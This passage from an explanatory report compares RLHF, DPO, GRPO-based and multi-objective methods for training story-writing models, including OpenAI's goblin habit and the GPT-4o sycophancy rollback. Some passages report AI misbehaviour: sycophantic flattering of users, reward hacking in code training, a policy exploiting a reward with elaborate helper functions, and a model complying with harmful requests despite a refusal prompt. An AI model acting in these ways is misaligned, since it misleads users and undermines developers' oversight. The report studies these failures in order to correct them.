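where d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. DPO's error shrinks faster as comparisons accumulate, but it starts higher when β is small. If both models have d features, DPO overtakes RLHF at n = d/β². At β = 0.1, that is 100 comparisons per feature, or 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 features. If the developer adjusts β to suit the amount of data, the two errors shrink at the same rate, and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage.

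Nika and colleagues also studied rewards that the reward model cannot represent. In that case, RLHF keeps a fixed error however many comparisons the developer collects, while the developer can reduce DPO's error by adjusting β. If a reward model is too simple to capture what readers like in stories, more labels will not fix it.

Shi and colleagues use their theory to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Ivison and colleagues had good reward models, which favours RLHF. In Rafailov and colleagues' film-review test, the reward model was small and had little training, which favours DPO. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and nobody has tested it on fiction.

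### Cost, stability and control

Offline DPO needs by far the least compute and memory of these methods, because it uses only the policy and the reference model and generates no responses during training. PPO also needs a reward model, a value model and responses generated during training, which is slow. GRPO removes only the value model. Online DPO saves memory by training on two responses per prompt, and the semi-online version saves time because many machines can generate responses in parallel between updates.

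DPO is also easier to run, though it still needs tuning. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters at three values of β, and found that DPO's results were more sensitive to β than their own method's. Good values of β also vary between experiments. Ivison and colleagues settled on 0.01 for offline DPO, five times the value that worked best in the online story experiments. In online training, Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and had to change an optimiser setting to make them more stable. Developers still try several versions of DPO before settling on one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compared offline, length-normalised and online DPO, and ways of combining offline and online training.

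A separate reward model gives the developer more to inspect and adjust. Before training any policy, the developer can test the reward model on new pairs of stories to check, for example, whether it always scores sentimental endings higher. The developer can then use it to train several policies, and can add a length penalty or change the balance between goals without collecting new labels. Offline DPO trains the policy directly on readers' preferences, so the main way to change what the policy learns is to change the pairs and train again.

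Retraining with offline DPO takes little compute, so it is a good way to find out which data works. A developer who wants less sentimental endings could train one policy on all the pairs, another without the pairs in which the sentimental ending won, and a third with new pairs written for the purpose, then ask readers to compare the stories. If the best policy still has faults that the old pairs don't cover, the next step is to have it write new stories and collect judgments of those.

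## RLMR and the control of several writing goals at once

A request for a story usually involves several goals. The lighthouse story should be good and stay under 500 words, and the developer may also want the model to use fewer similes. GRPO trains on one number per draft, so the developer has to combine these goals into that number. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward model for quality with a check of the prompt's requirements, and recalculated the penalty for breaking them in every group of drafts.

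### Why one reward was not enough

Liao and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to score quality, using 200,000 human-labelled pairs. They prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to turn each request's requirements into a checklist and test the response against it. A response passes only if it meets every item, so a story one word over the limit gets the same failing result as one that ignores the prompt.

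One example in the RLMR paper asks for an advertising slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. The reward model gives 8.9 to a 13-word slogan and 9.0 to a 16-word one, so training on quality alone would favour the slogan that breaks the limit.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on 8,739 writing prompts, using different rewards:

| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval (% won) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
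|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

The first two tests mainly measure writing quality, and the last two measure how well the model follows instructions. WriteEval is the team's own benchmark. An LLM judge compares the model's response with the one human experts chose as the best of six from strong models, which is why the win rates are so low.

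Trained on the quality reward alone, the model wrote better but followed instructions less well. Its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which made length limits hard to meet. Trained on the requirements alone, the model got its best ComplexBench score and its worst writing scores. Averaging the two rewards avoided both extremes, but RLMR did better than averaging on all four tests.

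### How RLMR sets the penalty

Suppose the policy writes four drafts that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for quality, and the best one breaks the word limit. The average is 0.65, so without a penalty the best draft has an advantage of +0.25. Subtracting a penalty δ from its score also lowers the group's average by δ/4, and its advantage becomes

(0.9 − δ) − (0.65 − δ/4) = 0.25 − 0.75δ

This is negative only when δ is more than one third. Here are the advantages of all four drafts at different penalties:

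| Penalty | 0.9 (too long) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −1.25 | +0.55 | +0.45 | +0.25 |

With a fixed penalty of 0.2, training would still make the overlong draft more likely. But a very large penalty, such as δ = 2, gives even the worst draft a positive advantage, because that draft is compared with the heavily penalised one.

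RLMR calculates the smallest penalty that puts every rule-breaking draft below the group's average by at least a margin γ:

δ = [n × (m + γ) − S] / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k is the number that break a requirement, m is the highest quality score among those k drafts, and S is the sum of all the quality scores. With γ = 0, the example gives (4 × 0.9 − 2.6) / 3, which is one third. With γ = 0.05, it gives 0.4.

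The minimum penalty changes from group to group. If the 0.7 draft is also too long, the penalty rises from one third to one half. If only the 0.4 draft is too long, it needs no penalty, because its advantage is already negative.

When every draft in a group breaks a requirement, a penalty has no effect because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the advantages unchanged. RLMR discards these groups and samples other prompts. It also discards groups whose quality scores are all very high or all very low.

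The formula doesn't fully explain why RLMR beat the simple average. Averaging quality with a pass-or-fail score gives the advantages the same signs as a penalty of 1 does. That penalty is more than enough in the example, and is too small only in groups where most drafts fail. Much of the gain in writing quality came from discarding uninformative groups. Without that step, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 above the average of the two rewards. Its lead in following instructions remained about as large, at 3.9 points on ComplexBench and 3.1 on IFEval, so the adjusted penalty probably helps most with following instructions.

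### What human readers thought

People also compared responses to 200 of the WriteEval prompts. RLMR's response won 45.5% of the time against the model trained on quality alone and 33.5% against the model trained on the average. The other comparisons were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure, perhaps because that rate excludes ties.

In one case, a doctor wants to answer a patient's thank-you letter with a reply that opens and closes with specified sentences. The model trained on quality wrote a warm letter but left out the opening sentence, and scored 3 out of 5. The model trained on the average included both sentences but wrote something like a form letter, and scored 2. RLMR's letter scored 4. The missing sentence lowered the score less than the lifeless writing did, so readers don't always treat a broken requirement as a complete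 failure, although the checker does.

The results are better evidence about practical writing than about fiction. Liao and colleagues class only 51 of WriteEval's 890 prompts as fiction or stories, and many of the rest ask for things like reports, plans and business emails. A short story may have few firm requirements. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that writes new criteria for each request, which should suit story prompts better than one fixed standard.

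### Keep the quality, use fewer similes

Suppose a developer likes the model's stories but wants fewer similes. Fixing this is easier than diagnosing an unplanned habit because the developer already knows which trait to change.

The easiest thing to try is an instruction in the prompt, but this can backfire. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that instructions to avoid clichés mostly failed to reduce the models' reliance on a few stock openings. In one case, the share of stories with the most common opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

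With separate rewards, the developer first needs a way to count similes. A program can search for phrases such as "like a", but it will miss some similes and count some phrases that aren't similes, so an LLM judge may do better. The developer also needs a target, because a model that never uses a simile would be odd too. *Antislop* (2025) finds overused words and phrases by comparing a model's stories with human writing, and the same comparison could supply a normal rate for similes. The new reward is then

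quality − w × (number of similes above the target)

Suppose one draft has a quality score of 0.8 and five similes too many, and another scores 0.7 and has one too many. At w = 0.01, the first draft gets the higher reward, 0.75 against 0.69. At w = 0.05, the second does, 0.65 against 0.55. The weight w is how much quality the developer will give up to remove one simile. Changing w requires running reinforcement learning again, but not retraining the quality model or relabeling its data.

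With ordinary DPO, the developer has to build the new goal into the preference pairs. The developer could relabel the existing pairs so that the story with fewer similes wins whenever the two are close in quality. But each label records only which story won, so a reader or a reward model has to estimate how close the pair was. Or the developer could collect new pairs from readers who have been told about the new goal. Either way, the developer then has to retrain the policy.

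Changing β won't do the job. It changes how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the direction depends on the pairs.

When a developer plans to change something measurable, separate rewards give more direct control than DPO, because the developer can state the trade-off as a number. But each DPO training run takes much less compute.

### Adding a second goal to DPO

Several methods remove some of DPO's disadvantage. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective DPO, which adds other goals to the loss. Let readers' preferences have weight v and a simile score s have weight 1 − v. The derivation follows DPO's, except that the policy's implicit reward now stands for the weighted sum of the two. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(z), where

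z = [margin − (1 − v) × (s(preferred) − s(rejected))] / v

and the margin is the same as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose readers' preference for story A over story B corresponds to one point of reward. A has five more similes than B, and each simile lowers s by one point. At v = 0.9, the ideal margin is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so training favours A. Lowering v to 0.8 changes the margin to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so training favours B even though the labels are the same.

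In Zhou and colleagues' tests, training one model to balance helpfulness and harmlessness took 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on a weighted reward. The results were generally as good or better. However, automatic evaluators did all the judging, and neither of the two tasks was fiction. Each new value of v needs another training run. And if the two stories in a pair have the same number of similes, the extra term is zero, so the method can't learn about similes from that pair.

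The developer can fix that last problem by making pairs that differ in a single trait, as *StoryAlign* did for some of its training data. Here, a model could remove most of the similes from the policy's own stories, and the developer would label each rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. Both versions have the same plot and characters, so the label clearly concerns the similes.

These pairs are easy to produce, but they contain no information about general quality, so the developer should mix them with ordinary pairs and check that the rewrites aren't dull. The policy might also learn other habits of the rewriting model. When the two texts in a pair are this similar, DPO is especially likely to lower the probability of the preferred text as well as the rejected one.

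### Mixing models that have already been trained

Another approach is to train one model for each goal and mix them afterwards. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages the models' weights. In a mix of 70% of a model trained for quality and 30% of a model trained to avoid similes, each new weight is 0.7 times the first model's plus 0.3 times the second's. A developer can then try 80% and 20% without further training. The models must have the same architecture and starting point.

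Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, mix the models' output probabilities instead. At each step, their method picks the token with the highest value of

π₁(token)^w × π₂(token)^(1 − w)

After "The fog lay on the water", the quality model might give "like" a probability of 60% and a full stop 40%, while the model that avoids similes might give them 10% and 90%. With w = 0.9, "like" scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.43, and a simile probably follows. With w = 0.7, the full stop scores higher, by 0.51 to 0.35.

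The formula comes from the ideal policy for a reward with a KL penalty. If each model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), multiplying them in this way gives π_ref × e^([w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂]/β), which is the ideal policy for the weighted reward. The result is exact for whole responses and approximate when the method chooses one token at a time.

Averaging the networks' weights has no such guarantee, and Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy may not lie anywhere between the trained models. In a test with three goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), mixing probabilities produced 12.8% more reward overall than averaging weights. Retraining on the combined reward still gave a better balance of harmlessness and humour. Mixing probabilities also requires keeping every model in memory and running all of them for each token.

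These methods work with models trained by reinforcement learning as well as by DPO. Reinforcement learning can also produce a single model that a developer adjusts through the prompt. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) put the rubric in the prompt during training and score the response against it. In principle, a developer could then add "uses similes sparingly" to the rubric for a new story without changing the model.

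| Method | What the developer can change without retraining | What a new goal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | Nothing in the trained policy | A way to score the goal, then a reinforcement learning run |
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing in the trained policy | New labels or pairs, then a DPO run |
| Multi-objective DPO | Nothing in the trained policy | A way to score the goal, then a DPO run for each weighting |
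| Averaging networks' weights | The balance between existing goals | One more trained model |
| Mixing output probabilities | The balance between existing goals, even for each request | One more trained model, and memory to run it |
| Rubric in the prompt | The criteria, if the model follows new ones well | An edit to the prompt |

### When changing a weight doesn't work

Reward weights seem to offer precise control, but they can fail when goals are correlated. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small training step improves a goal if its score has a positive covariance with the total reward across the policy's responses, and harms it if the covariance is negative. For a weighted sum, the covariance of goal m with the total is

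λ₁ Cov(r_m, r₁) + λ₂ Cov(r_m, r₂) + …

where the λs are the weights.

Suppose the quality model gives higher scores to stories with similes, so the scores for quality and for avoiding similes have a covariance of −0.6, and each score has a variance of 1. With equal weights, each goal's covariance with the total is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so both improve. With 30% of the weight on quality and 70% on avoiding similes, quality's covariance with the total is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so quality falls. If the weights are swapped, the covariance for avoiding similes is −0.12, and the model would use more similes even though the reward penalises them. Both goals improve only if each has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight, and that range can shift during training as the policy changes.

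Lu and Jiang saw a similar pattern in a small model trained on instructions with checkable requirements. With equal weights, its score for following the requirements rose by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while helpfulness fell by 0.04. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total reward on 42% of the prompts. In a summarisation test, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source because such short summaries have little room for errors, but they left out nearly all the content. A simile penalty could also shorten the text, because the easiest way to avoid similes is to write very little. Counting similes per thousand words would remove some of that incentive.

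The covariance rule didn't predict the collapse of the summaries, because it describes only one small step at a time. Lu and Jiang's own method, which raises a goal's weight when its covariance gets too low, didn't prevent the collapse either. Correlations also affect rubrics because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, overlapping criteria change the effective weights. If three of a rubric's eight equally weighted criteria reward plain prose, plainness counts for three eighths of the score, whatever the developer intended.

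A weight can also have little effect when one goal is much easier than the other. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for length. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

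One possible reason is that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four stories are equally good and differ only in their similes, this division cancels the weight on similes, so a weight of 0.05 gives the same advantages as 0.5. Liu and colleagues' own method, GDPO, avoids this problem by normalising each reward separately before applying the weights. But reducing the weight had little effect even with GDPO. They attribute this to the model maximising the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight.

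Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable.

The simile request already has this form, because "keep the quality" is a condition. The developer could give a bonus for avoiding similes only to stories that score at least as well on quality as the old model's typical story. A dull story without similes would earn no bonus. But the threshold is only as reliable as the quality model. If that model gives higher scores to stories with similes, few stories without them will reach the threshold. Before training, the developer can score a few hundred drafts for both goals to see how many drafts without similes pass, and have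 readers check some of the ones that fail.

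## OpenAI's goblin problem and the correction of one unwanted habit

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers, usually as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful style. OpenAI first had to work out why its models were doing this, whereas a developer who wants fewer similes knows from the start what to change.

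### How OpenAI noticed

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

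The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

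The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but not why the goblins multiplied from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training.

### Auditing the rewards

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, and to check how the reward signals had scored them. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because a fantasy story is more likely to mention goblins than an answer about tax, and the two may score differently for unrelated reasons.

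For each reward, the quantity of interest is

uplift = average score with the word − average score without it

Here are made-up scores for four answers to one science question:

| Answer | Mentions a goblin | Accuracy reward | Personality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | No | 1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 6.9 |

The uplift is 0 for accuracy (0.5 − 0.5) and +0.7 for personality (7.7 − 7.0), so the personality reward is the suspected cause of the habit.

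In OpenAI's audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by such words should do so in about half. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

Even a slight bias toward goblins can be enough, because standard GRPO gives a tiny bonus the same effect as a large one when the answers in a group are otherwise equally good. It cancels the weight on similes in the same way.

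Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, which the reward was supposed to favour. A positive uplift therefore doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring both versions of the answer.

The audit also depends on knowing which word to search for. Comparing the model's word frequencies with those of human writing, as *Antislop* does, could identify candidates, but some preferences may not show up in any obvious word. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's hidden preference reached the policy through its scores. The part of the reward that carried the preference made up only a few per cent of the variance, and removing that part stopped the transfer.

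### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the personality reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses written without it. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06%.

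Some spread is unsurprising because the same network generates the responses under every prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others, and a reward applied only to Nerdy responses doesn't discourage that.

Reusing the model's outputs as training data probably made the problem worse. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A model that imitates such examples mentions these creatures more often, and some of its outputs can end up in the next round of training data.

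*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a habit that spread in a similar way in code. A policy learned that programs with helper functions tended to earn high rewards. It then wrote such elaborate helpers that the main function's declared name no longer matched anything in the code. The total reward barely showed the problem, but a separate count of mismatched names did.

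In a later experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small models on responses that mentioned goblins. They trained some models with the default prompt, some with a prompt describing a persona, and some with first one and then the other:

| Prompt during training | Goblins with the persona prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
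| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with a persona prompt kept the habit almost entirely within that persona. The habit also stayed largely confined when the prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. But if a model had already learned the habit under the default prompt, persona training raised the rate outside the persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. Reusing goblin-filled outputs as general training data could therefore have made the habit spread further during later personality training. However, the experiment used imitation, while OpenAI saw the habit spread during reinforcement learning.

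Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that applied only under the default prompt. In one model trained with a generic assistant prompt, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A similar penalty in reinforcement learning on code nearly eliminated a form of reward hacking under every prompt, including the one used in training. That is desirable for reward hacking, but a developer who wanted to keep a playful style in one personality would need to check that the penalty didn't remove it there too.

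### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 needed another

OpenAI made four changes:

1. In March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, it retired the Nerdy personality. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses fell.
2. It removed the reward that favoured creature words from training.
3. It filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data.
4. It added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex.

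The last change was necessary because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the instruction appears twice in the published prompt. OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, for users who enjoyed the creatures.

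Developers can change a prompt in minutes, but the learned habit stays in the model and can still affect its output. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them without a system prompt, and still accepted 26.2% with a system prompt instructing it to refuse.

Having a separate reward for the Nerdy personality helped OpenAI find the cause and remove it from future training without relabelling any comparisons. The removal was also easy because OpenAI was dropping the personality anyway. To keep Nerdy, it would have needed to correct the reward, perhaps by subtracting a penalty for mentioning irrelevant creatures. But the habit still spread beyond Nerdy, and removing the reward didn't remove the habit from existing data or from models that had already learned it.

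### The same repair after DPO

The following hypothetical example shows how a developer might fix this habit in a model trained by DPO. Suppose the model writes goblins into stories that don't call for them, and its training data contains 100,000 preference pairs. A search finds 600 pairs in which only one story mentions a goblin, and the goblin story won in 420 of them. If the word made no difference, the goblin story would have won in about 300, give or take 25.

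Readers may have enjoyed the goblins, or they may have preferred livelier stories that happened to contain them. A model trained with DPO can pick up the habit either way. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains that DPO can reduce its loss by using a feature that predicts the winner, even if that feature didn't affect the choice.

The developer could delete 240 of the 420 pairs that the goblin story won, leaving 180 wins and 180 losses. Deleting all 420 would be a mistake, because the goblin story loses every remaining pair and training might then discourage goblins even in fairy tales. The developer could instead edit irrelevant goblins out of the preferred stories, which would keep the readers' other judgments. Either way, the developer would then run DPO again from the original reference model.

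Before changing any preference pairs, the developer should count how often goblins appear in stories written by the reference model. If the habit came from supervised fine-tuning, removing it from the pairs won't remove it from the model, and DPO will keep the policy close to a reference model that already has it.

The developer can also repeat OpenAI's audit by comparing DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), for stories with and without goblins. This would show whether DPO had strengthened the habit, but not which preference pairs caused this. With a separate personality reward, the developer can at least narrow the search to one part of the training.

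Experiments on other habits suggest that repairing the preference pairs sometimes works. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined a model that had learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity had changed and looked for pairs whose two responses differed in the same way. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, and dropping the data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses cut it by 84%.

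The same method failed in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO, although the training pairs contained no obvious examples of this behavior, and removing up to 60,000 pairs barely helped. Much of the data paired preferred responses from a large model with rejected ones from a small model, and the large model gave in to users far more often. Training on these pairs with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%, but this is hardly a practical fix because it also teaches the model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

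Goblins are easier to search for than sycophancy, but a habit can persist after the training data is filtered even when its wording is obvious. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a small experiment with supervised fine-tuning, trying to stop a model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained wording like this, yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the habit. Their best guess is that the model had picked up many such habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning brought them out.

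### When user ratings became a reward

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

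Sycophancy had no telltale word to count, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. Results from its general tests and a small user trial looked good, but the trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

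OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A developer can roll back an update without first finding the cause of the problem, but this also discards any improvements in the update. A rollback would have been less useful against the goblin habit, which had built up over several models.

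OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. GPT-5.1 came out about six months later, and OpenAI counted how often the model mentioned goblins only because a researcher had happened to notice a few mentions.

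## Creative Priming and the loss of variety in trained models

Trained models repeat plots, openings and moods as well as single words like OpenAI's "goblins", so ten stories about a lighthouse from one model may differ only in their details. Researchers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse. A flawed reward can cause it, but preference training also narrows a model's output even when the reward is accurate. Creative Priming, a method from November 2026, is meant to restore variety by training a second model to supply the first with ideas.

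### How an accurate reward narrows the output

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to end the story with the keeper delivering the letter or burning it. Readers choose the delivery in 55% of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, which the reward model has learned correctly. For simplicity, all stories with the same ending get the same score.

Under the ideal policy that RLHF and DPO share, the odds of a delivery are e^(0.2/β) to 1:

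| β | Odds of a delivery | Share of stories with a delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 0.05, the odds are e⁴ to 1, so only 2% of the stories end with a burned letter, although that ending won 45% of the comparisons. This happens even though the reward model is accurate and the policy is optimal for the objective.

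Without a KL penalty, the ideal policy would write the highest-scoring text every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out when the ideal policy is this narrow. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. For any two responses, the ideal policy satisfies

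log [π*(A) / π*(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

Two common conditions leave one kind of response dominant:

- **The rewards differ and the KL penalty is weak.** At β = 0.001, a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.
- **The rewards are equal, but the reference model strongly favours one response.** The last term is then zero, so the odds stay as they were. If the reference model writes 20 deliveries for every burning, so does the ideal policy, whatever the value of β.

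In practice, training can narrow the output further. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small model the same reward for writing 1 or 2, so the ideal policy would have kept the original odds. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

Adjusting β is a poor way to control variety. Suppose the reference model writes 20 stories that end in a delivery for every one that ends in a burning, but burnings score 0.2 higher. The two endings are equally common at β = 0.2 / log 20, or about 0.067. Burnings make up 27% of the stories at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.02. A third ending with its own score and starting probability would probably need a different β.

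GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Among responses above a quality threshold, their method raises the reward of the unlikely ones so that the ideal policy writes all of them equally often. In a test on chat prompts, the better of two versions produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, versus 4.0 for GRPO, and also scored higher with a separate reward model. But the average difference in meaning between answers was the same as with GRPO.

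This method is also harder to apply to stories because it relies on the probability of the exact text, which is lower for longer stories and for odd phrasing. A developer could end up rewarding length and strange wording along with unusual plots.

### Where models lose their variety

This argument covers training on preferences or rewards, but models can lose much of their variety earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines of models that all began as the same 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

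| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned to imitate answers from only two other models, and lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, but its own fine-tuning data came from more sources. It regained some variety before DPO removed much of it again. DPO can therefore remove a lot of variety or very little, depending on how much the model has when that stage begins.

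On story prompts, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, while the finished Think and Instruct models' stories amounted to about 2.6. Think's vocabulary became more varied during training, so its stories were similar but used different words. An LLM judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety on these prompts, but its stories were no better than the base model's. Its training didn't reward creative writing, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning on stories would preserve variety.

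A second study more clearly implicates DPO in the loss of variety. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of published stories and had each write five continuations. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the variation among the five to 83% of the base model's level. DPO reduced it further, to around 40% of that level, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changed it little.

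A developer might accept a narrow default if users could still get something different by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that training can also make models worse at responding to such requests. In their October 2026 experiments, they used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train models to favour one value over another, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the second effect worse.

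When the models failed to take an assigned view, it was usually because they could no longer tell which answer matched it. They rarely refused a request they understood. Fine-tuning them only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. The experiments didn't involve fiction, but a developer whose model now writes only hopeful endings can check whether it can still write a convincing bleak one on request.

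### Giving unusual stories more weight in DPO

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO so that it learns more from unusual stories that readers liked. They measure a story's deviation, δ, by how much it differs from the other stories written to the same prompt. The loss for each pair becomes

−δ × log σ(margin)

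where δ is the preferred story's deviation and the margin is the same as in ordinary DPO.

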